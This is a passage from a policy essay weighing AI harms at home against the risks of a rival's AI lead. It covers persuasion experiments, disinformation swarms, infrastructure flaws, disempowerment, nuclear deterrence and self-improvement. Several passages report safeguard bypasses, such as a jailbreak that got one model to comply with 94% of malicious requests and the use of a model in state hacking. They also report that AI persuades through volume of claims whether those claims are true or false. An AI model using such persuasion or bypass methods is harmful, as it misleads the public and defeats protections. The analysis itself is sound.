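The evidence is strongest for the middle step, from automation to unrest and radical voting. Labour-saving machines caused riots in England, and robots moved some European voters towards the radical right. In England the effect was smaller where labourers had other work within reach. Generous benefits and job protection seem to have kept rising unemployment from feeding the far right in Europe, but that finding covers unemployment from any cause, and the robot studies did not test it. The first step, from AI to widespread job losses, is only partly established. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but nobody has yet found it displacing experienced workers on a large scale, and the self-feeding slump in Citrini's essay would happen only if governments and central banks did not intervene. The evidence is weakest for the last step, from unrest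 to social collapse, and consists mainly of a disputed theory and cases such as Germany, where many other things had already gone wrong.

Germany did not collapse in Tainter's sense either. The Nazi state kept order, collected taxes and put people back to work, and it had more offices and ranks than the republic it replaced. Germans lost self-government and their rights, and the physical ruin came later, from the war the regime started. Judging by that case, the worst realistic result of mass job losses is that extremists take over a working state, rather than the state falling apart. Karp warns that Americans would have "far fewer rights" if China led in AI, and the German case shows that a country can inflict a similar loss on itself.

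The first sign that the danger was growing would be a gap among experienced workers like the one already seen among 22-to-25-year-olds. Another would be unemployment rising while output also rose, since output falls in an ordinary recession. If a government then cut benefits to protect its budget, it would be repeating the German policy most clearly linked to extremist votes.

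## Could AI weaken the trust, institutions and infrastructure a society depends on?

AI could badly harm a country even if nearly everyone stayed in work. People also depend on information they can trust, working courts and universities, electricity and payments, and rulers who have some reason to look after them. AI could damage each of these, though the evidence is much better for some of the dangers than for others.

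### Fake crowds and persuasive machines

Online propaganda used to need many staff to write posts and run accounts, which limited how many people a government could engage. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026) that AI removes this limit. They describe a "swarm" of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a common aim while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. Platforms used to catch networks of automated accounts because the accounts behaved alike. A swarm could be harder to catch because each account could have its own slang and posting hours.

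A swarm would do its damage mainly by faking agreement. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, which works well as long as those people have made up their own minds. An opinion repeated by a thousand accounts is no better evidence than the same opinion stated once. Schroeder and colleagues say that under certain conditions swarms could also harass journalists and politicians until they leave public life, and spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until people will accept a postponed election. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, concludes that the components exist but that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use.

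There is much stronger evidence that AI can change people's minds once it has their attention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

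Compared with the control chat, ordinary members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI systems by about 13. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had outperformed them did not significantly improve their results. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised them by about 7 pence.

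The AI seems to persuade people mainly by making many claims. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Accuracy mattered much less, since false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. This is more worrying for public trust than the size of the effect, because listeners can't be relied on to discount what a dishonest AI tells them.

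The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If a campaign could get one voter in ten into such a conversation, average opinion across the electorate would shift by about 1.3 points that day, and about 0.2 points of that shift would remain by the following year. A shift of 1.3 points could matter on the eve of a close election, but changing someone's attitude to a policy doesn't necessarily change their vote. The participants were also paid to take part in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, which is more time than most voters would give a stranger.

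Tailoring messages to each reader may also add less than people fear. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds conflicting results. One study found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but a larger one found only small gains from personalisation and much larger gains from filling messages with facts.

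Earlier alarms about online manipulation mostly proved exaggerated. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that 1% of users saw 70% of the material from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Before the 2024 elections, many people expected deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) to mislead voters on a large scale. Kapoor and Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to change work slowly, examined 78 cases of AI use in elections that year. Half involved no deception, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. These findings are only partly reassuring about swarms, because journalists can debunk a single deepfake, but a swarm's personas can answer objections for months.

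Suspicion of manipulation can do harm even when nobody knows whether the manipulation worked. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate, Călin Georgescu. The court acted largely because of what voters might have seen online, although nobody established how many votes the campaign had changed. The state withstood the disruption, as Romanians voted again in May 2025 and the winner took office.

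### Courts, universities and the press

*How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), argues that AI threatens the rule of law, higher education and the free press, which they consider essential to democracy. In their view, these institutions stay useful because people inside them can challenge one another and change the rules without losing the public's acceptance. They argue that AI undermines this by eroding expertise, making decisions that nobody has to answer for, and replacing the contact between colleagues through which people learn and disagree.

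AI could weaken courts, for example. Young lawyers learn judgement by doing research that senior lawyers criticise, and judges give reasons that the losing side can challenge on appeal. If software does the research and drafts the judgment, young lawyers learn less, and the judge signs reasons that nobody at the court worked out. Better software wouldn't solve this, because people check a tool less as it becomes more reliable. According to Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey accept that point and say that in most cases the damage comes from AI that is working exactly as intended.

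The best evidence that AI erodes expertise comes from medicine. In 2025 researchers reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths. The doctors found such growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. Nobody seems to have measured anything similar among judges or reporters.

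In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning risk model, among other methods, to choose which claims to investigate. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and many could not find out why. The software was only part of the cause, because Dutch law also required full repayment for small errors, and officials and judges enforced it for years. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, which shows that accountability still worked, though far too late for many families.

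Errors by lawyers have been discovered much faster. Since 2023, courts in several countries have caught lawyers citing cases that a chatbot had invented, and have fined some of them. These incidents support Hartzog and Silbey's worry about expertise, since the lawyers had not done the reading. They also count against the idea that courts are close to ruin, because opposing lawyers and judges looked up the citations and found that the cases did not exist.

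Even the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who praises Hartzog and Silbey's paper in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, says its argument is really about current approaches to AI, not all possible ones. The paper's gloomiest forecast, "institutional dissolution", applies to a world "without rules", according to the passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025). A review of the paper on the legal site Jotwell also points out that polls showed confidence in institutions falling long before chatbots appeared. Institutions can also lose the trust of people they exclude. Many people cannot afford a lawyer, and a chatbot that explains an eviction notice may make the courts more accessible to them. Hartzog and Silbey identify a plausible cause of slow decline, but nobody has shown how fast it works or whether the harm outweighs such benefits.

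### Essential services

On 21 October 2026 several European governments took their own websites offline. The cause was two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about three quarters of websites by one tracker's count, according to *European governments shut down online services as hackers exploit critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without a password. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to Gulf News' *Websites across Europe taken down as PHP flaws spark alarm* (2026).

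The Dutch closed DigiD, the login residents use for public services, and French local government sites went down, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). Finland's state IT provider withdrew government services and its Danish counterpart shut a national platform for schools, according to Geo News' *Critical PHP flaw 'PHP2Shell' triggers global website shutdowns* (2026). The websites of the Port of Rotterdam and some Dutch hospitals also went down.

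Officials, not hackers, took these sites offline, as a precaution until they could install a fix, which PHP's developers released that afternoon. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, saw early attacks. But the American cybersecurity agency CISA had no evidence of real exploitation when it issued its warning, according to InfoCity's *Из-за критических уязвимостей PHP по всему миру отключают сайты государственных ведомств* (2026), and Belgium's authorities had recorded no attacks on Belgian sites. The incident shows that one fault can interrupt public services in many countries on the same day, but it affected websites and logins, so it is not evidence that attackers can use such a fault to cut off power or water.

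AI probably makes such days more frequent. OpenAI and a security firm called Calif each reported the PHP flaws privately in August, independently and on the same day. Geo News links the discovery to an AI-driven surge in disclosures, with the number of software flaws found in 2026 on course to roughly double the previous year's record. If two defenders can find the same flaws on the same day, an attacker with similar tools could too.

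The same tools help repair software. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and fixed 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average. PHP's volunteers needed about two months to prepare their fix, and someone leaked the details a day before the planned release. If AI had cut that to a week, there would have been much less time for a leak.

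But a fix doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. WordPress, the most popular website software, runs on PHP, but its automatic updates do not update PHP. PHP's developers no longer issue regular updates for version 8.1 or earlier, and small sites often depend on a hosting company to update PHP for them. Meanwhile, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, and AI can do that quickly too. Finding more flaws should make software safer in the long run, but the danger is greatest in the next few years, while AI finds flaws faster than hospitals and town councils can install the fixes.

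Past attacks on essential services give some idea of how much disruption they can cause. In December 2015 hackers, probably Russian, cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. In May 2021 criminals broke into the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution, and panic buying emptied petrol stations. In both cases people could fall back on manual work or wait, and neither country came close to collapse.

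Hackers have since used AI in real intrusions. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude for 80% to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations, and had got into a few of them. Supporters of the rival-first claim can reasonably treat this as evidence of what a rival would do with better AI. But the attackers used an American model, so America's lead in AI did not protect the targets. Faster patching and manual backups for essential services may protect a country more than extending its lead by a few months.

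### Rulers who no longer need their people

AI could also weaken governments' reasons to treat their citizens well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these reasons include not only voting but also the state's need for people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. A government that starves or terrorises its population loses revenue and risks a mutiny. If AI does most of the work, profits from AI can replace income tax, software can replace officials, and surveillance systems and autonomous weapons can replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. People could still have the vote, but governments could lose most of their reasons to respect the result.

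AI could weaken a society's institutions even if no AI system rebels. Kulveit and colleagues suppose that companies and officials each sensibly choose cheaper and better AI systems, and that those who refuse lose out to those who don't. They list competition between states as one of the main pressures. A government that insists on human staff will fear falling behind a rival that is automating its army and administration. The claim that a rival will get there first is therefore one of the arguments most likely to persuade a country to start replacing its own staff with AI.

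Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar case in *The Intelligence Curse* by comparing AI to oil. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and leave many people poor. One explanation is that a ruler who gets his money from natural resources gains little by educating his subjects. Drago and Laine argue that such a state builds what it needs to export oil and neglects the schools. They expect AI to have a stronger effect because oil states still need people to run things and oil eventually runs out.

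The evidence from oil states is mixed, as they acknowledge by quoting a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. From 1995 to 2014 both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how much each ruler feared for his survival, since a ruler who feels threatened has a reason to win loyalty by providing services such as hospitals. A ruler with automated police has less to fear from a revolt, so AI would weaken the pressure that seems to have helped Omanis.

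Norway is a more hopeful case. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has some of the best public services in the world, but it was a stable democracy before it found any oil. Some researchers doubt that the resource curse exists in politics. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not make them less democratic, although other scholars have challenged their method. If they are right, a democracy that comes to depend on AI profits might stay democratic.

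Pensioners are another problem for the theory. Most of them do not work or serve in the army, and many pay little income tax, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group. Votes alone seem to give them considerable power. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have working children who expect to retire one day, and that people still staff the police and courts that protect pensioners' votes. Nobody knows whether voting would still give people power in a country where almost everyone was in the pensioners' position, because no such country has existed.

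Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises such scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) for including only feedback that makes matters worse and for showing societies drifting towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people form unions, vote for new parties and smash machines, as the threshers did in 1830. He still expects serious conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, because people react to what they think is coming. For example, customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, even if its finances were sound.

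No country is close to losing its need for workers, so the theory is a forecast with no direct evidence yet. Drago and Laine propose checking it by tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies. In 2022 that share was 11.5% in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. If it climbed towards the 30% that Norway gets from oil, or the 75% that Saudi Arabia does, governments would be starting to rely on income that doesn't come from their citizens' work. As in Nazi Germany, people would lose the ability to govern themselves while the state continued to function.

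### When separate harms meet

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the dangers described so far should not be judged one at a time, even if each looks survivable by itself. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which one extremely powerful AI causes disaster, with an "accumulative" one. In the second kind, smaller harms build up and weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

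Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has polluted public debate, and governments watch everyone. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People ignore the authorities' instructions because they have learned to distrust every announcement. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another. She offers the story as a thought experiment and attaches no probability to it.

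She answers the objection that past civilisations fell without ending humanity by pointing out that today's world is far more interconnected. She cites Covid-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. But Covid is an awkward example for her. It killed millions of people, closed schools and cut output sharply when trust in many governments was already low, yet no major state collapsed, and scientists produced vaccines within a year. Jedlička complains that her account, like that of gradual disempowerment, leaves out how societies notice trouble and respond.

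A chain of events that starts with something like the PHP flaws shows how much of the idea rests on evidence:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A serious flaw in widely used software becomes public before most operators can install a fix. | Observed in October 2026. |
| Governments take public services offline as a precaution. | Observed in October 2026. |
| Attackers with AI disable benefit payments, hospitals and power in several countries for weeks. | Mostly conjecture. Known attacks on power and fuel caused trouble for hours or days. |
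| AI accounts persuade many people that their own government staged the outage. | Partly observed. AI persuades well in experiments, but nobody has shown a swarm doing this in a crisis. |
| Agencies recover slowly because they no longer have staff who can do the work by hand. | Conjecture, with a hint from the Polish doctors. |
| People withdraw their savings, riots spread and the government postpones elections. | Each has happened for other reasons, but not as a result of the earlier steps. |
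| The state cannot restore order or basic services for years. | Conjecture. |

The first two steps have already happened, so the risk depends on the other five. Suppose each of those has a 20% chance of following from the one before. The chance that such a flaw leads all the way to collapse is then 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000. If years of damage to trust, skills and public finances raised each figure to 50%, the chance would be about 1 in 32. That is roughly a hundred times higher, although no single step is even three times as likely as before. These percentages are invented, but the arithmetic is the best argument for taking Kasirzadeh seriously. Someone who studied only one step would see a moderate increase and miss the much larger increase in the chance of collapse.

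By the same arithmetic, the risk of the whole chain would fall by four fifths if the government in the second case kept enough trained staff and paper procedures to cut the chance of a slow recovery from 50% to 10%. Mass unemployment would raise the risk, since angry people with no savings are more likely to riot when payments stop. Keeping people who can run a hospital or a benefits office without computers costs money, but neither that nor retraining displaced workers need slow work on better models.

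## What could a rival do if it got there first?

Karp asks people to weigh harm at home against the danger of a rival getting the best AI first. That danger depends on how much power the rival would gain and how long it could keep it. The boldest claim came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the first country to build superintelligence could defeat any other, even one with nuclear weapons.

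Aschenbrenner argues that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company can run millions of copies of them, and progress stops depending on how many talented people it can hire. He expects the systems to become superintelligent soon afterwards, giving their owner the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers who can work around the clock designing weapons. He expects a century of military progress in under ten years. Robots would also take over physical work and build more robots and factories, so the leader could outproduce everyone else. He imagines billions of drones, hacking that cripples an enemy's forces, and sensors good enough to find the quietest nuclear submarine.

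He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but its weapons were 20 to 30 years behind those of the American-led coalition. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

The comparison gives a rough way to convert a lead in AI into a lead in weapons. If military research made a century of progress in a decade, it would be moving about ten times as fast as usual. A two-year lead in AI would then equal 20 years of ordinary progress, roughly the gap in the Gulf War, and a three-month lead would equal two and a half years. For three months to match the Gulf War gap, research would have to move about 80 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner says a lead of months might still be decisive. If AI improved fast enough, a few months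 could separate systems about as capable as people from far more capable ones, and he thinks the better systems might win by hacking alone.

The Gulf War is also a weaker precedent than it looks. The military analyst Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's technology worked so well partly because Iraqi units were badly trained and had prepared their positions poorly. And Iraq had no nuclear weapons to threaten the coalition's cities with.

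Aschenbrenner describes a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains that whoever holds such an advantage could destroy its opponents' defences cheaply and at little risk, then use threats or force to shut down every other AI programme. Shutting them down would make the advantage permanent, whereas a country that is merely far ahead can lose its lead if a competitor makes rapid progress for a few years.

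### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, makes a more cautious case. It compares two futures. In one, the American government closes the loopholes in its controls on chip exports, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, the loopholes stay open, and Chinese models trail by only a few months while Chinese companies and armed forces adopt them faster. The introduction mentions China overtaking America, but the bad future the paper describes in detail is close to a tie, with no Chinese monopoly on superintelligence.

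Anthropic's first concern is repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish others, which limited how much they could repress. AI could remove that limit. In Xinjiang, in western China, security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, and better AI would make such a system cheaper and more thorough. This is a serious danger to people in China whether or not China gets there first, because a government can automate its police with models that are a year behind the best. An American lead would help only if it kept such governments from getting good models and chips. Most Americans would be affected only if China exported the system or gained power over their country.

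Who gets cyber capabilities first depends much more on who leads in AI. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. With it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to get further into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws.

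The paper makes a similar argument about weapons. China's armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic says a government could field a new capability in targeting or swarm coordination in "weeks, not years". That is plausible for a software update to drones an army already owns, but much less plausible for anything that needs a new factory.

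Anthropic also expects that the political system where the best AI is built will shape the rules and norms for using AI everywhere. This is its vaguest claim, though Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers also often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, so a terrorist could use one even if the Chinese government didn't want that.

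Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: how capable a country's models are, how well its own economy and government adopt them, how widely it sells them abroad, and how politically stable it stays during the economic transition. It considers capability the most important and largely sets stability aside, though it says stability will be "a critical advantage". By this reckoning, social upheaval at home is one way a country could lose to China.

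The paper also predicts a continuing contest, with no point at which one side wins for good, though it says an American lead could reinforce itself by attracting allies, customers and scientists.

Anthropic would profit from much of what it proposes. It sells access to Claude, so it loses business when Chinese developers copy Claude's abilities through distillation and offer cheaper models. It wants Congress to make clear that such copying is illegal, and it wants the government to tighten limits on the chips its Chinese competitors need and help sell American AI abroad. Transformer lists export controls among the policies that American companies have used the China story to promote. Readers can check the paper's claims about chips and safety tests against other sources, but its judgement of how much a lead matters, which helps Anthropic most, is harder to check.

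### Three sizes of advantage

People who warn about a Chinese lead often mean very different things by it. The following table separates three sizes of advantage.

| China's advantage | What it could do | What the advantage would justify |
|---|---|---|
| A few months on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) | Find software flaws first, improve existing drones first, win customers and prestige. | Protecting networks, repairing software quickly and keeping a capable AI industry. |
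| A lasting economic and military edge | Grow faster, set technical standards, put pressure on smaller countries, fight better in a regional war such as one over Taiwan. | Heavy spending on AI, industry and defence, and some disruption at home. |
| Dominance over all rivals | Disarm other countries, stop their AI programmes and dictate terms. | Almost any harm at home from which the country could recover. |

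Karp's claim that either America or China will win depends on the third row being true. Anthropic's paper is mostly about the second row, though its example of Mythos belongs to the first. The White House officials who define victory as a world running on American technology also mean something like the commercial side of the second row. The differences in size matter because speakers often support a claim about dominance with evidence about benchmarks. That evidence supports the claim only if a small lead grows into a lasting edge and the edge grows into dominance.

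### Lead in what?

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, disputes the first part of that chain. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he challenges Amodei's September 2026 claim that a Chinese lead would put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard asks which lead Amodei means, since one country could have the best model for mathematics while the other had better robots, more factories using AI or stronger cyber defences.

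He proposes asking whether a claimed lead works outside a benchmark, whether the other side has countermeasures, whether the holder can use it on a large scale and whether it will survive the next release. Mythos does well on the first question because it found real flaws in real software. It does less well on durability, since a flaw stops being useful once everyone has installed the fix. America had first access to Mythos, but this has not enabled it to dictate anything to China. A hostile government might have used those months more aggressively, but the result would still have been a burst of espionage and sabotage that ended when the other side caught up.

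Drones, by contrast, require minerals, factories, trained crews and supply lines, so better software only helps a country that has these too. Bauschard offers this as a reason for calm, but it could equally be worrying, because China manufactures far more than America does. Amodei wrote in 2025 that even if the two countries' AI were equally good, China could put more talent and money into military uses and might take a commanding lead with the help of its industrial base (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). If he is right, America would need better AI to stay level overall. That supports staying close to the frontier or ahead of it, but the argument still concerns the second row of the table.

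The Chinese government also seems to care more about getting AI widely used than about having the best model. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), it aims by 2030 to have an AI industry worth $100 billion that adds more than $1 trillion of value in other industries, so it expects at least ten times as much from using AI as from selling it. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that China is trying to gain influence through models that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export. Success would give it customers, and some leverage over countries that run their hospitals and ministries on Chinese systems. China couldn't switch off a model those countries had already downloaded, whereas a closed American service can be switched off, but they would still depend on China for new versions and often for hardware.

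Nobody can say how large a lead is enough without agreement on what the lead is for. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington, "How far ahead is far ahead?" None of them had a clear answer. Qian also thinks many claims of a Chinese advantage mistake plans for achievements, resources for usable capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture.

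A Chinese official can reasonably conclude from recent history that America uses its technological lead to hold China back, and would do so more thoroughly if the lead were larger. The introduction to Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes nearly a decade of American attempts to contain Chinese technology. They began with restrictions on the telecoms company Huawei, continued with Biden's chip controls, and now reportedly include talk of banning Chinese models from America. The same history shows the limits of a lead, because America's advantage in chips has slowed Chinese AI but not stopped it.

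### Would nuclear weapons still protect the country that came second?

To dominate all its rivals, a state would need a way round nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AI will provide one. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war mainly because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but nobody can safely invade it. Before 1945 the bigger economy could usually win a long war. In a confrontation between nuclear powers, each side tries to make the other back down by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can prevail over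 a stronger opponent.

A state that led in AI could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all of its opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent could fire them, or by stopping nearly all of those it fired. To destroy them first, the leading state would have to find and hit every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse realistically.

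A first strike would have to be extremely reliable to destroy an entire nuclear arsenal. Suppose the victim has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. If the attacker also had missile defences that stopped nine out of ten of the surviving weapons, its chance of escaping without a single hit would rise to about 82%. Even that extraordinary technical achievement would leave nearly one chance in five of losing at least one city. Few leaders would accept those odds unless they thought waiting was even more dangerous. A Chinese attack on the United States would be harder still, since America has well over a thousand deployed warheads, many on submarines at sea.

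The victim can also respond, even without advanced AI. Fearon suggests using more decoys, separating command systems more strictly from outside networks, and building missiles that change course unpredictably. Submarines could hide in large lakes like Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where an enemy's navy cannot follow. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a desperate state could find other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

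Fearon objects to the argument that a superintelligence would find a way past all these defences. If people can credit it with any ability they like, he argues, they can make every defence useless, and policy discussion becomes impossible. He adds that racing would make little sense in that case either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He allows one exception, an AI that could control the minds of commanders or whole populations. The persuasion effects found in the experiments described earlier are far weaker than that.

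Fearon assumes that the victim would notice the danger and adapt, and the best reply is that it might not have time. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The leader could then quickly build enough sensors, missiles and interceptors to make a disarming strike realistic, while countries with weaker AI struggled to build countermeasures in time. Fearon's assumption is reasonable if this build-up takes ten years, but much less so if it takes one. However, the leader would first have to mine the metal, build the factories and launch the satellites, and an opponent could see much of that happening. Decoys are also cheaper and quicker to make than the systems needed to see through them. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further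 and says that the advantage of being first would end mutual deterrence altogether. That follows if the winner's head start is as overwhelming as the article says, but the size of that head start is in dispute.

Fearon accepts that AI could give a state significant military advantages short of dominance. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A country whose AI could disable an enemy's communications while protecting its own might win a conventional war, at least while the advantage lasted. Both are good reasons to worry about falling far behind. But he expects defenders to gain more than attackers in general, because advancing soldiers have to expose themselves to better sensors and more accurate fire.

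Leaders might also act on a false belief about what a rival's AI can do, as Karl Mueller argues in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues. A government that expected to be disarmed might attack first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) therefore treat the belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage as a danger in itself. They recommend making America's AI industry resilient enough to deter attack, much as the superpowers protected their nuclear forces during the Cold War.

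### Inventing AI and using it

Inventing the best AI might not give China a lasting economic edge, according to Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), his testimony to a Senate committee, he argues that long-run growth depends less on a country's ability to make breakthroughs than on its ability to spread them through ordinary firms, which he calls diffusion capacity. He cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists and impressed many Western observers, but its factories were slow to adopt what the scientists produced.

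Ding thought China had a similar weakness. He split the measures in a widely used 2020 innovation index into invention and diffusion. China ranked about 14th in the world on average for invention, close to America's 12th. For diffusion, China averaged 47th and America 27th. American firms were also more than twice as likely as Chinese firms to use cloud computing in 2018.

These figures are old, and the Chinese AI industry has changed a great deal since. In 2023 Ding wrote that Chinese language models trailed by years, but Anthropic now puts the gap at several months or more. More recent figures on adoption partly support him. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% in China. China had more users, about 150 million to America's 58 million, because its population is larger,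 but the share of workers using AI is a better guide to productivity than the total. Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026) reports that Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies Chinese technology, also thinks China's lead in adoption may be smaller than many people assume.

Ding's thesis complicates the case for slowing AI down to protect society. If national power comes from using AI widely, a government has less reason to rush the next frontier model but more reason to hurry existing ones into offices and factories, which threatens jobs. Ding's own proposals would do less damage than this suggests. He wants public centres that help small businesses adopt AI and more AI training at community colleges, which could also help displaced workers find new jobs.

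Ding told the senators that his argument applied mainly to economic growth and less to military power. This exception is large because a government needs only one working copy of a hacking system to use it. But he noted that the first army to field an advanced system may take much longer to spread it through all its units. Anthropic's "weeks" may therefore be a more realistic timescale for the first drone squadron than for the whole air force.

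### Copying, theft and self-improvement

A lead also lasts only as long as the follower cannot copy it. Anthropic says Chinese companies have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the outputs of American ones. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing restricted chips. Spies could also steal a trained model, because it is a set of computer files. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that American companies were so poorly protected that China could easily steal their most important methods. He thought a researcher could explain many of these methods in an hour's phone call.

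Advocates of the rival-first claim use these facts to argue for tighter security, but the facts also weaken their claim. If Chinese companies have stayed close to America by copying, American companies could presumably stay close to a Chinese leader in the same way. They could do so legally if the leader published its models, as Chinese developers often have. This protection is imperfect, because China might guard its secrets better than Silicon Valley does. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies are already starting to keep their best models to themselves. If a leader stopped selling its best AI and used it only internally, followers couldn't distil it and would have to rely on theft.

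The strongest argument that a small lead could become decisive rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. As Amadori and colleagues describe it, human researchers now limit the speed of progress, but once AI replaces them, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The first country to reach this stage would therefore keep extending its lead.

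A lead of a few months could matter much more in the future than it does now, even if the follower never falls further behind in time. If the follower is always six months behind and the leader's research ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to three months, the same six-month lead makes the leader 4 times as capable. With a doubling time of one month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

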